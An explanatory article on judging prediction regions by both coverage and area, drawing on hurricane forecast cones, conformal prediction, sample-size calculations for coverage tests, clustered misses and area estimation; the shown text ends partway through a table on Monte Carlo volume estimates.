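# Evaluating prediction regions by coverage and area, at 90 and 99 percent confidence

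## What a prediction region promises, and why coverage or area alone cannot judge it

A prediction region is a set of possible outcomes that should contain the actual outcome with a stated probability. Forecasters use one when a single best guess would hide too much uncertainty. Instead of marking one point on a map, for example, they draw a shape that should contain the outcome with 90 percent probability. In one dimension, the region is a prediction interval, such as a temperature between 12 and 17 degrees. Statisticians judge regions by how often they contain the outcome and by how large they are, and neither measurement is much use without the other.

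Hurricane forecasts are a familiar example of prediction regions in two dimensions. According to the US National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, the "cone" on its maps encloses a set of circles along the forecast track, one for each of eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. The Center sets each circle's radius so that two-thirds of its forecast errors from the past five years fall inside. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 39 nautical miles one day ahead and 200 five days ahead.

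Each circle is a prediction region for the position of the storm's centre. The probability that goes with it, here two-thirds, is its nominal level. Statisticians write this level as 1 − α, where α is the allowed rate of misses, or outcomes that land outside the region. Over many storms, about one centre in three should therefore fall outside a two-thirds circle. But Henson (2026), in *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season*, cites a survey of more than 2,800 Floridians in which nearly half assumed that the cone showed every track the storm might take.

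In 2026 the National Hurricane Center is also testing a cone at the 90 percent level. Its *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* replaces the circles with ellipses. One axis of each ellipse reflects errors along the track (the storm moves faster or slower than forecast), and the other reflects errors across it (the storm drifts left or right). Errors along the track tend to be larger, so a circle is too wide for its length. Henson reports that the Center had to widen and lengthen the cone only slightly to go from 67 to 90 percent.

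The ellipses' actual coverage needs to be checked against observed storms. The Center bases each axis on the 90th percentile of one kind of error, but its public descriptions do not include the rule for combining the two percentiles into a joint 90 percent region. If the half-axes were simply the two percentiles, and the errors were independent and normal, the ellipse would contain the storm's centre only about 74 percent of the time. The axes would have to be about 30 percent longer to reach 90 percent.

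### Coverage, calibration, area and sharpness

Empirical coverage is the share of test cases in which the region contained the outcome. If 890 of 1,000 regions contain the outcome, the empirical coverage is 89 percent. A method is calibrated if its coverage equals the nominal level, apart from sampling error. It is overconfident if its coverage is well below the nominal level and underconfident if its coverage is well above it.

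"Calibration" also has a wider sense for forecasts that consist of a whole probability distribution, where it concerns all levels at once. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that a model can have correct coverage at one nominal level and be miscalibrated at others. Passing the test at 90 percent therefore does not show that regions at other levels, such as 99 percent, have correct coverage.

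Coverage is also an average over cases. Statisticians call the average over all cases marginal coverage and the average over cases of one kind conditional coverage. Suppose half of all storms move slowly and half move fast. A method that covers 97 percent of the slow storms and 83 percent of the fast ones has marginal coverage of 90 percent, but it misses 17 percent of the fast storms.

The size of a region is its length in one dimension, its area in two and its volume in three or more. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictions are. Area is the natural measure of sharpness for regions, and a smaller area means a sharper forecast. *Polyhedral Predictive Regions For Power System Applications* (Golestaneh, Pinson and Gooi, 2018) uses both coverage and sharpness to evaluate forecasts of wind and solar power. Unlike coverage, sharpness does not depend on the outcomes, so a forecaster can compute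 the area of Wednesday's region on Monday but has to wait until Wednesday to learn whether the region contained the storm.

Large regions have drawbacks. Golestaneh and colleagues write for engineers who use robust optimisation, which means choosing a plan that works for every outcome in the region. A larger region forces a more conservative plan, because the plan must also cope with combinations of wind and sun that hardly ever occur. With hurricanes, large regions can reduce public attention. Henson describes the Center's two-thirds level as a compromise, since a much wider cone would include more people year after year, perhaps with no significant impact each time.

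Prediction regions are easy to confuse with confidence regions. A prediction region is for an outcome, such as where the next storm will be, while a confidence region is for a fixed but unknown parameter, such as the average position of all storms of some type. Suppose someone observes 100 points scattered around an unknown centre, with variance 1 in each coordinate. A 90 percent confidence region for the centre is a circle of area 0.145, while a 90 percent prediction region for the 101st point has area 14.6, about a hundred times as much. With more data, the confidence region shrinks towards zero area, but the prediction region stays at about 14.5, because the next point will scatter however well anyone knows the centre. A Bayesian credible region for a parameter behaves like a confidence region in this respect. Haußmann and colleagues stress a practical advantage of prediction regions,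 which is that anyone can check whether the new observation falls inside one without knowing a true parameter.

Regions come in several shapes:

- An ellipse contains all points within a certain distance of the forecast, with distance stretched to match the spread and correlation of the errors.
- A rectangle combines one interval per coordinate, which makes it easy to read but wastes area in corners where outcomes seldom fall.
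- A highest-density region consists of the densest points of a forecast distribution, taken until they hold the required probability; it is the smallest region that does so, and it may fall into separate pieces.

For a normal distribution, the highest-density region is an ellipse, but the choice of shape often depends on how the region will be used. Golestaneh and colleagues prefer regions with flat sides because these keep a linear planning problem linear, whereas an ellipse makes it a harder kind of problem. They also examine the convex hull of a set of simulated scenarios, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. A forecaster cannot choose the hull's nominal level beforehand, and its empirical coverage can be anything from zero to one.

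### Setting the size from past errors

Given a shape, how large should the region be? One answer is to trust the forecaster's own probability model. Another is conformal calibration, which sets the size from errors on past cases that the model has not seen. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the procedure in four steps, which for storms would run like this:

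1. Split the past cases into two parts and fit the forecasting model on one part only.
2. For each case in the held-out part, compute a score that is larger the worse the outcome fits the forecast. The distance between the forecast position and the actual one will do.
3. Sort the n held-out scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 held-out storms and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest distance.
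4. For a new storm, let the region be every point whose score is no larger than that value. Here it is a circle around the new forecast, with the 90th smallest distance as its radius.

The reason this works takes only a few lines. The method assumes that the held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Then the new storm's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all 100 errors. It is among the 90 smallest with probability 90 percent, and in exactly those cases the storm lies inside the circle. (Ties can only push the coverage up.)

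Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the guarantee for any model and any sample size, provided the data are exchangeable. A bad model makes large errors, so its regions are large, potentially infinite. The guarantee also holds for any score, but they call the choice of score "the single most important decision when implementing conformal prediction", since a poor one can produce regions too large to be informative. The guarantee covers only the marginal average, so the method with 97 percent coverage for slow storms and 83 percent for fast ones would satisfy it.

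The National Hurricane Center's operational circles use nearly the same method, without the small correction from n to n + 1. The exchangeability assumption is the weak point because forecasts improve. According to the Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season*, the five-day Atlantic radius fell from 213 nautical miles in 2025 to 200. This makes the region sharper, reducing its area by about 12 percent at the same nominal level. But if forecasts keep improving at this pace, the errors from 2021 to 2025 will be slightly larger than those of 2026, and the circles will contain somewhat more than the nominal two-thirds of storms.

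### Three forecasters

A small artificial example makes the case against using either measurement alone. Let the outcome Y be a point in the plane with

Y = X + noise,

where each coordinate of X is normal with mean 0 and variance 9, and each coordinate of the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Think of X as the part of a storm's movement that today's observations reveal, and of the noise as the part that nobody can foresee.

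The informed forecaster observes X and draws a circle centred on it. Because of the noise, the outcome falls farther than r from the centre with probability exp(−r²/2). This equals 10 percent when r² = 2 ln 10 ≈ 4.605, so the 90 percent circle has radius 2.15 and area π × 4.605 ≈ 14.5.

The uninformed forecaster ignores X, so it draws the same circle around the origin every time. Without X, each coordinate of Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 9 + 1 = 10, so r² has to be ten times as large, and the area is 144.7.

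The overconfident forecaster uses X and centres the circle correctly, but halves its area to 7.2. Halving r² raises the miss rate from 0.1 to the square root of 0.1, or 0.316.

| Forecaster | Centre of circle | Radius | Area | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | X | 2.15 | 14.5 | 90% |
| Uninformed | the origin | 6.79 | 144.7 | 90% |
| Overconfident | X | 1.52 | 7.2 | 68.4% |

All three forecasters call their circles 90 percent regions. Judged by coverage alone, the informed and uninformed forecasters are equally good, however much data we collect, because both cover exactly 90 percent. Yet the uninformed forecaster's circle has ten times the area of the informed forecaster's. If X had variance 99 instead of 9, it would be a hundred times as large and still cover 90 percent. Choosing by area alone would favor the overconfident forecaster, who misses 316 storms in every thousand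 instead of the promised 100.

Neither coverage nor area alone is enough to judge a prediction region. A forecaster who declares the whole plane with probability 90 percent and the empty set otherwise achieves exactly 90 percent coverage whatever the outcome, but these regions give no information about it. A forecaster who always declares the empty set achieves the smallest possible area, but the region never contains the outcome.

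Conformal calibration would fix the overconfident forecaster's coverage but would not reduce the uninformed forecaster's area. For the overconfident forecaster, with distance from X as the score, it would increase the radius to about 2.15 and the area to about 14.5. For the uninformed forecaster, with distance from the origin as the score, it would leave the area at about 144.7, because the circle already has the right coverage. Calibration would only resize the circle, so it could not make up for the information this forecaster didn't use.

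### Sharpness subject to calibration

The usual way to combine the two measurements comes from Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*: maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration works as a condition and sharpness as the thing to improve once a method meets it. In the example the overconfident forecaster fails the condition, and of the two who meet it the informed forecaster has the smaller area. (Scores that charge for area and misses together reach the same verdict with one number.)

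They came to this rule because the standard check of the time had passed bad forecasters. In their simulation, they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and forecasts the correct distribution. The "climatological" forecaster always forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, much like the uninformed forecaster in the plane. For each outcome, Gneiting and colleagues computed the probability that the forecast had given to lower values. If a forecaster is calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Over 10,000 outcomes, both forecasters produced essentially flat histograms, but the ideal forecaster's 90 percent intervals are 3.29 wide and the climatological forecaster's are 4.65 wide.

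Another forecaster in the same simulation, taken from the meteorologist Hamill, picks at random among three faulty rules. One centres the forecast half a unit too high, another centres it half a unit too low, and the third centres it correctly but gives it too large a variance, 1.69. Every forecast is wrong, but the faults so nearly cancel that the departure from perfect calibration never exceeds 0.0032, and the histogram again looks flat.

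Forecasts from newer models can still be calibrated without being useful. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025), which studies a common type of statistical model, shows that even when the quantity to predict is a constant, many families of forecasts pass the calibration check while differing substantially in spread.

The sharpest calibrated forecast might not be the best one, because a forecaster could perhaps be calibrated and yet sharper than the true distribution. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that this cannot happen if the notion of calibration is strong enough, and that maximising sharpness under such a notion leads to the ideal forecast. They deliberately stated the conjecture loosely, and they showed that none of the three kinds of calibration they define is strong enough alone. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic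 forecasting with calibration* (Pal, 2009) proves a weak form of it. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives a cleaner result for "autocalibrated" forecasts, meaning that across all the occasions when the forecaster issues a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. For such forecasts, minimising loss is the same as maximising sharpness.

Marginal coverage at 90 percent is a far weaker condition than autocalibration. The rule is still right for regions, but a small area should count in a region's favor only to the extent that the calibration check was demanding.

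### Coverage and size as two kinds of error

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, describe coverage and area in the much older terms of hypothesis testing. Each point on the map is a candidate for the storm's position. We add each candidate separately to the record of past cases and test the hypothesis that the enlarged record is exchangeable, meaning that the candidate looks like just another case. The prediction region is the set of candidates that the test does not reject.

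A test can go wrong in two ways. A type I error is the rejection of a true hypothesis. Here it means rejecting the point where the storm actually goes, which is a miss, so a coverage of at least 1 − α is the same thing as a type I error rate of at most α. A type II error is the failure to reject a false hypothesis. To get one, replace the real outcome with a decoy, a point drawn uniformly from the whole map. The test fails when the decoy lands inside the region, and the chance of that is the region's share of the map. Hence

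expected area of the region = area of the map × type II error rate.

Suppose the three forecasters work on a square map of 40 by 40 units, with area 1,600. The informed forecaster has a type I error rate of 10 percent and a type II error rate of 14.5/1,600, or 0.9 percent. The uninformed forecaster has the same type I rate but a type II rate of 9 percent. The overconfident forecaster lowers the type II rate to 0.45 percent by letting the type I rate rise to 31.6 percent. Few statisticians would judge a test by only one of these rates, and prediction regions should also be judged by both.

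Classical testing theory fixes the type I error rate and then looks for the test with the lowest type II error rate. For prediction regions, this means fixing the coverage and minimising the expected area. Neyman and Pearson showed in 1933 that the best test rejects where the data are most likely under the alternative relative to the hypothesis. Here the alternative is a decoy that is equally likely to land anywhere on the map, so the best region leaves out the points where the real outcome has the lowest probability density, given what the forecaster knows, and keeps the densest part of the distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that, among all methods that guarantee coverage of 1 − α for every exchangeable distribution, the conformal method whose score is one divided by the conditional density of the outcome has the smallest expected area at any sample size. In the example, the density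 falls with distance from X, so this score ranks points by their distance from X, and the best regions are circles like the informed forecaster's.

In practice nobody knows the true density, so the theorem serves as advice to estimate it as well as possible. Also, "expected" refers to an average over all cases. When some cases are noisier than others, the method with the smallest average area gives the noisy ones regions too small to reach 90 percent coverage and makes up the difference by covering the quiet ones more often. Tibshirani and colleagues compare this method with a common alternative that scales each region to the local noise. The alternative has a larger average area, but its coverage is closer to 90 percent in every kind of case when its noise estimates are accurate.

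## Measuring coverage against the nominal level

Measuring coverage is mostly counting. It is harder to decide whether 890 hits in 1,000 test cases are evidence that a method falls short of its nominal 90 percent coverage.

### Counting hits

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set the test cases aside at the start, and keep them out of training, calibration and the choice between methods.
2. Draw a region for each test case without looking at the outcome.
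3. Record a hit if the region contains the outcome, and divide the hits by the number of cases.
4. Put a binomial confidence interval around that share and see whether it includes the nominal level.

The first step is easy to break by accident. In an exercise from Angelopoulos and colleagues, someone calibrates regions for two models and keeps the model with the smaller error on the calibration data. The coverage guarantee held for each model taken alone, but it no longer holds for the selected one. A test set loses its value in the same way once someone has used it to pick a method.

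For regions in two or more dimensions, a hit means that the whole outcome lies inside the region. Two independent 90 percent intervals, one per coordinate, contain both coordinates only 81 percent of the time. In *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024) found a subtler case of this problem when estimating an aircraft's position from camera images of a runway. After they smoothed the estimates along one approach, each of the three position coordinates was still calibrated, but the joint region for all three was not.

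The interval in the fourth step contains every value of the true coverage that is consistent with the observed count. If the cases are independent, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses this distribution directly and excludes a candidate value if it gives a probability below 2.5 percent to a count at least as extreme as the observed one. It contains the true value at least 95 percent of the time, and usually more, so it tends to be wide. The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation, with the variance calculated from each candidate value. For 890 hits in 1,000, the Wilson interval runs from 86.9 to 90.8 percent and the Clopper–Pearson interval from 86.9 to 90.9 percent. Both include 90 percent, so this count is not evidence against the method.

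The textbook interval, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails near 100 percent. With 499 hits in 500, it runs from 99.4 to 100.2 percent, so it includes impossible values and excludes 99 percent. The Wilson interval runs from 98.9 to just under 100 percent, so it includes 99 percent. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites a 2025 finding that intervals of the textbook kind contain the true value too rarely on small benchmarks for language models.

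Miscalibration is hard to detect with a small test set. Pernot (2022), in *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*, checked published 95 percent intervals for the vibrational energy of 99 molecules. The intervals contained 92 percent of the reference values, which Pernot could not distinguish from the nominal 95 percent.

### How many test cases it takes

The standard error of an empirical coverage is √(α(1 − α)/m), where α is the allowed miss rate and m is the number of test cases. With 1,000 cases it is 0.95 percentage points at the 90 percent level and 0.31 at 99. Users of a 99 percent region care about the misses, and because these are much rarer, the standard error is larger relative to the allowed miss rate. It is about 31 percent of that rate at the 99 percent level, compared with 10 percent at 90.

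So measured coverage can be close to the nominal level and still be weak evidence of the method's true coverage. Suppose a 99 percent method misses 15 times in 1,000, which is 50 percent more often than it should. The Clopper–Pearson interval for its coverage runs from 97.5 to 99.2 percent and still includes the nominal level.

With 500 cases, a calibrated 99 percent method should miss five times on average. A method whose true coverage is 98 percent should miss ten times on average, but it will miss five times or fewer in about one test out of 15. An exact test at the usual 5 percent significance level rejects only at 11 or more misses. The 98 percent method reaches that count 42 percent of the time, so the test passes it more often than not, even though it misses twice as often as a 99 percent method should.

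The table gives the number of independent test cases needed to detect a shortfall with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. Power is the chance that the test detects the shortfall.

| Nominal level | True coverage | Misses, relative to allowed | Cases for 80% power | Cases for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 1.1 times | 7,250 | 9,780 |
| 90% | 80% | 2 times | 86 | 121 |
| 99% | 98.9% | 1.1 times | 80,000 | 108,000 |
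| 99% | 98% | 2 times | 980 | 1,400 |

A one-point shortfall in coverage is easier to detect at the 99 percent level than at the 90 percent level, because at 99 percent it doubles the misses. Detecting the same relative excess of misses, however, takes about eleven times as many cases at 99 percent as at 90 percent. These sample sizes come from a normal approximation. An exact binomial test needs one or two hundred more cases than the last row shows, because misses come in whole numbers.

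### Noise from the calibration set

Conformal methods set a region's size from errors on held-out data, so their measured coverage depends on both the test sample and the held-out sample. A different held-out sample would have given a different radius, and so a different coverage on all future cases.

The size of this effect does not depend on the model or the data, provided that the cases are independent draws from one distribution and no two scores tie. For each of the n calibration scores, some share of all future cases would score lower, and these shares behave like n independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method's threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. The coverage on future cases is therefore the k-th smallest share, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1),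 which is the usual marginal guarantee.

The formula also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. If k is larger than n, there is no k-th score, and the region has to be the whole plane. A finite threshold requires n to be at least (1 − α)/α, which is 9 cases at the 90 percent level and 99 at the 99 percent level (Marques F., 2023, *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*).

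With n = 100 at the 99 percent level, just above the minimum calibration size, k is 100, so the threshold is the largest calibration score. The chance that coverage falls below c is then c to the power 100. More than half of all calibration sets give coverage above 99 percent, but 13 percent of them give less than 98 percent, and 5 percent give less than about 97 percent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the term "bad calibration" for draws of this kind. The marginal guarantee fixes only the average coverage, and how often bad draws occur depends on the lower tail of the coverage distribution.

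| Calibration cases | Threshold at 90% | One set in 20 covers less than | Threshold at 99% | One set in 20 covers less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91st smallest score | 84.8% | largest score | 97.0% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 88.4% | 991st | 98.4% |
| 10,000 | 9,001st | 89.5% | 9,901st | 98.8% |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, because coverage at the 90 percent level then typically lies between 88 and 92 percent. That advice suits the 90 percent level better than the 99 percent level. One in twenty calibration sets of 1,000 cases produces at least 16 percent more misses than the nominal rate at the 90 percent level, and at least 56 percent more at the 99 percent level. Marques F. calculates that 2,429 cases keep the coverage of a 90 percent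 method within one percentage point of its target nine times out of ten. Keeping a 99 percent method within a tenth of a percentage point, which is the same relative precision, would take about 27,000.

Aiming for coverage above the nominal level protects against an unlucky calibration sample but makes the region larger. With 1,000 calibration cases, using the 996th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 991st gives 95 percent confidence that coverage is at least 99 percent. With fewer than 299 cases, even the largest score does not give that assurance.

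All this applies to split conformal prediction, which holds out data for calibration. Full conformal prediction uses every case for both fitting and calibration, and its coverage can vary far more from one dataset to the next. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which the guarantee holds on average over datasets, but a share of roughly α of the datasets give a region that never contains the outcome.

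The variance from calibration is about α(1 − α)/n, nearly the same formula as for the test set, and the two variances add. With 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation of the measured coverage at the 90 percent level is about 1.34 points instead of 0.95. An evaluator who ignores the calibration noise and only checks whether the result lies within 1.96 binomial standard errors of 90 percent will reject a correct conformal method about one time in six.

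A binomial interval therefore estimates the coverage of one region-drawing rule with its threshold already fixed. It does not measure whether the method that produced the threshold covers 90 percent on average over calibration sets, though people often use it for that. To check average coverage, the evaluator can use the exact distribution that Marques F. derives for a finite test set, which includes the noise from both the calibration set and the test set, or repeat the calibration many times with fresh data.

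### Coverage at many levels

A single test set is enough to check every nominal level, by drawing regions at 1 percent, 2 percent and so on, and plotting the empirical coverage against the nominal level. The curve follows the diagonal if the method is calibrated and falls below it if the method is overconfident. Pernot adds a 95 percent confidence band, which matters with a small test set because even a perfectly calibrated method's curve strays from the diagonal by chance.

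Valentin and colleagues used such curves to compare three ways of estimating the aircraft's position, each on 300 simulated cases. With normally distributed measurement errors, all three curves followed the diagonal. When a quarter of the errors instead came from a distribution with three times the standard deviation, the curve for the fastest estimator, which assumes normal errors, left the diagonal, while the other two stayed on it. The curve alone does not identify the cause, because regions that are too small and regions in the wrong place both lower coverage.

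Many evaluators condense the curve into one number, such as the area between it and the diagonal. That area is the average error over all levels, so a serious error at 99 percent barely changes it. For example, the informed forecaster from the previous section draws circles around X on the assumption that the noise has variance 1. If the variance is instead 16 in 2 percent of storms, the true miss rate at allowed rate α is 0.98α + 0.02α^(1/16).

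| Nominal level | Actual coverage | Misses, relative to allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.1% | 1.02 times |
| 80% | 78.6% | 1.07 times |
| 90% | 88.5% | 1.15 times |
| 95% | 93.4% | 1.31 times |
| 99% | 97.5% | 2.48 times |

The 99 percent circles miss two and a half times as often as they should, but the average gap over all levels is only 0.9 points, which most readers would take as good calibration. A second forecaster who was two points off at every level up to 80 percent, and exact above that, would have an average gap of 1.6 points. Anyone who wants a 90 or 99 percent region should prefer the second forecaster, despite the larger average gap.

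The gap between measured and nominal coverage is hard to read at 99 percent partly because of the scale. A method that covers too much can be off by at most one point, while one that covers too little by one point already has twice the expected misses. Plotting the ratio in the last column instead of the difference makes the fault easier to see. Pernot tests a few levels separately (50, 75 and 95 percent), since narrow low-probability intervals have little practical use. Evaluating a 99 percent region requires testing the 99 percent level too. Haußmann and colleagues warn of a similar weakness in the expected calibration error, a common score for classifiers, because it averages over groups of predictions and can mask failures within them.

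### Misses that cluster in time

The binomial interval assumes that test cases are independent, but forecasts in a series rarely are. If 500 test cases come from 25 storms with 20 forecasts each, and misses within a storm have a correlation of 0.3, the 500 cases provide about as much information as 75 independent ones, so the binomial interval would be far too narrow.

Misses can also cluster because the forecast is faulty. A method that does not adjust its region when conditions become volatile can have the right coverage over ten years and still miss day after day in a crisis. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most of the literature tested only overall coverage and implicitly assumed errors of constant variance, even where this was clearly false. A correct forecast should miss with probability α each time, whatever happened before.

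Christoffersen's test of this compares the miss rate after a hit with the miss rate after a miss. Suppose 90 percent regions over 1,001 days give these 1,000 pairs of successive days:

| | Next day a hit | Next day a miss |
|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 825 | 75 |
| After a miss | 75 | 25 |

The overall miss rate is exactly 10 percent, as it should be at 90 percent confidence, but the rate is 8.3 percent after a hit and 25 percent after a miss. The independence test computes the log-likelihood of the sequence with two separate rates and with a single rate, and takes twice the difference, which is 21.4 here. If misses were independent, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. A second statistic of the same form tests whether the overall rate equals α. The sum of the two statistics tests both properties together, with a critical value of 5.99.

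Financial risk managers use these tests for value at risk, a loss limit that a portfolio should exceed on only, say, 1 percent of days. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) points out that older checks, including the "traffic light" system of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, typically count breaches without testing whether they cluster, even though consecutive days of unexpected losses deplete a bank's capital fastest. Such clustering is common. In *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026), every model that did not account for current conditions failed the independence test on returns of SPY, a fund that tracks the US stock market, with statistics from 4.71 to 56.46.

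At the 99 percent level, 1,000 pairs of days would contain only about ten misses, and independent misses would almost never fall on successive days. One back-to-back pair gives a statistic of 2.98, which passes, and two give 8.97, which clearly fails. With counts this small, the standard critical values are only approximate. Wallis (2001) recast the tests as chi-squared tests on tables like the one above and considered their exact distributions in small samples. The test also compares each day only with the day before, so it can fail to detect misses that recur every seventh day.

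Pooling several series creates the opposite problem, making independent misses look clustered. Suppose one series misses 2 percent of the time and another 18 percent, with the misses in each independent over time. Together they miss 10 percent of the time, but a miss probably came from the second series, so the chance of another miss right after it is 16.4 percent. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) deals with this in hourly forecasts for many betting contracts by comparing each contract's number of successive misses with the number expected by chance, given how often that contract missed.

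### Do conformal methods need to report coverage?

In *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, Boman (2026) argues that coverage "need not be reported as an evaluation metric" because conformal methods guarantee it. The benchmark compares scores for image classifiers, where a region is a set of possible labels. With a reasonably large calibration set, Boman writes, any deviation from 1 − α comes from chance or a faulty implementation. Good scores differ from bad ones in the size of the sets they produce.

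The argument is largely sound for that benchmark. Boman randomly splits each collection of images into calibration and test sets 100 times, with at least 10,000 images in each set. Coverages that are all close to the nominal level would not help anyone choose a score.

Still, Boman's own analysis contains an exception, a version of a popular score that is zero whenever the model's first choice is the correct label. If the first choice is right more often than 1 − α, the threshold is also zero, and the coverage equals the model's accuracy. With Boman's 97 percent accurate classifier, a nominal 90 percent set would cover 97 percent of cases, even without bad luck or a bug. Boman avoids this with a tiny tie-breaking term, but readers of another paper would need its coverage figure to know whether it does the same.

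Assuming the code is correct is also a large assumption, because readers usually cannot check it. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage for this reason. They split the data at random at least 100 times and compare the average coverage with what the Beta distribution allows. A deviation beyond that points to a mistake in the implementation. The check takes little compute because the scores need computing only once. A footnote in Boman's paper mentions a bug in the paper's first version that made one score look much worse than it was. Boman does not describe the bug, and measuring coverage would have revealed it only if it had also disturbed the calibration.

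Random splits can find bugs, but they cannot show whether the coverage guarantee will hold on next year's cases. Shuffling makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable, even if they come from different years or hospitals, so the coverage of a correctly coded method without ties, averaged over all possible splits, is exactly k/(n + 1) for any data. To check whether the guarantee will hold on new cases, the test cases have to come from a later period or a different place than the calibration cases.

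A moderate shift in coverage is hard to detect. Suppose next season's hurricane forecasts have errors 6 percent smaller than those used to set the National Hurricane Center's circles. If the errors are normally distributed, a circle meant to contain two-thirds of storms will contain about 71 percent. Detecting that difference with 80 percent power takes roughly 800 independent storms, which would take decades of Atlantic seasons to collect.

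## Measuring the area of a region

The area of a region can be measured from its geometry alone, without the observed outcomes. Rectangles and ellipses have exact area formulas, but other shapes need an estimate. The choice of units and averages can change which method looks better.

### Rectangles and ellipses

The area of a rectangle is the product of its two sides, and the volume of a box in d dimensions is the product of its d widths. This takes so little computation that *CONTRA* (Fang, Tan and Huang, 2026) uses it to tune a method as well as to evaluate one. Its boxes add a margin to each side of a forecast interval, and it chooses the relative margins that give the smallest average volume on the calibration set. This uses the calibration cases twice, so the conformal guarantee, which assumes margins fixed beforehand, no longer holds exactly.

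An ellipse with centre μ consists of the points y for which (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) ≤ q, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors and q is a threshold. Its area is πq√|Σ|, where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. For d dimensions, Meyer and Xu (2026), in *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction*, give the formula

volume = π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1) × q^(d/2) × √|Σ|,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

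If the errors follow a bivariate normal distribution with covariance Σ, the outcome falls outside the ellipse with probability exp(−q/2). The ellipse at level p therefore has q = −2 ln(1 − p), and

area = −2π ln(1 − p) × √|Σ|.

Since ln 0.01 is twice ln 0.1, the 99 percent ellipse has exactly twice the area of the 90 percent one. Conformal ellipses take q from past errors instead, so the ratio of their areas can be different.

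Suppose a storm's position errors have standard deviations of 60 nautical miles along the track and 40 across it, with a correlation of 0.5. Then √|Σ| = 60 × 40 × √(1 − 0.5²) = 2,078, and the ellipse has an area of about 30,100 square nautical miles at 90 percent and 60,100 at 99. Without the correlation, the 90 percent area would be 34,700.

Rectangles cannot benefit from correlation in this way. For independent normal errors, the smallest rectangle with 90 percent joint coverage is only 5 percent larger than the ellipse. At a correlation of 0.9, the ellipse shrinks to 44 percent of its uncorrelated area, while a rectangle made from two 95 percent intervals stays the same size and has 2.4 times the ellipse's area. (Part of that gap pays for extra coverage, because the rectangle then contains more than 90 percent of outcomes.)

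### Counting cells and random points

Many regions have no formula for their area. *Inferring the Origin Locations of Tweets with Quantitative Confidence* (Priedhorsky, Culotta and Del Valle, 2013) estimated where tweets came from. Tweets from users who gave "washington" as their location clustered around both the capital and the state on the opposite coast, so a good region for such a tweet has two pieces. The paper used highest-density regions, measured their area in square kilometres and reported it beside the observed coverage at the 50 and 90 percent levels. It is an early example of evaluating two-dimensional regions by both coverage and area.

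Counting grid cells gives the area of a region of any shape. The first step is to lay a grid over the map and compute the forecast density at the centre of each cell. Cells are then added from the densest downwards until they hold 90 percent of the probability. The area is the number of cells added times the area of one cell. For the informed forecaster's circle, with area 14.5, cells 0.1 wide give a count of about 1,450. The error is usually below 1 percent, because overcounts and undercounts along the edge largely cancel. If the grid is in degrees, the cells get narrower towards the poles, so each cell must be weighted by the cosine of its latitude.

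Grids quickly become too large in higher dimensions. A grid with 100 cells per axis has 10,000 cells in two dimensions, 100 million in four and 10²⁰ in ten.

A region's size is often estimated with random points. The method draws N points uniformly from a box around the region and multiplies the box's volume by f, the share of points that fall inside the region. The relative standard error is √((1 − f)/(fN)), so for a given N it grows as the region fills less of the box. On simulated data, Meyer and Xu use 50,000 points for each estimate, drawn from a box 1 percent larger than the range of the calibration errors. They score the same points with every method, so part of the noise cancels when they compare volumes.

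The share f falls sharply as dimensions are added. The table shows this for a standard normal distribution, whose 90 percent region is a ball of known volume, and a box from −4 to 4 on every axis.

| Dimensions | Share of the box inside the region | Expected hits in 50,000 draws | Relative error | Draws needed for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.6% | 11,300 | 0.8% | 34,000 |
| 4 | 7.3% | 3,650 | 1.6% | 127,000 |
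| 10 | 0.25% | 124 | 9% | 4 million |
| 20 | 0.0008% | 0.4 | no usable estimate | 1.3 billion |

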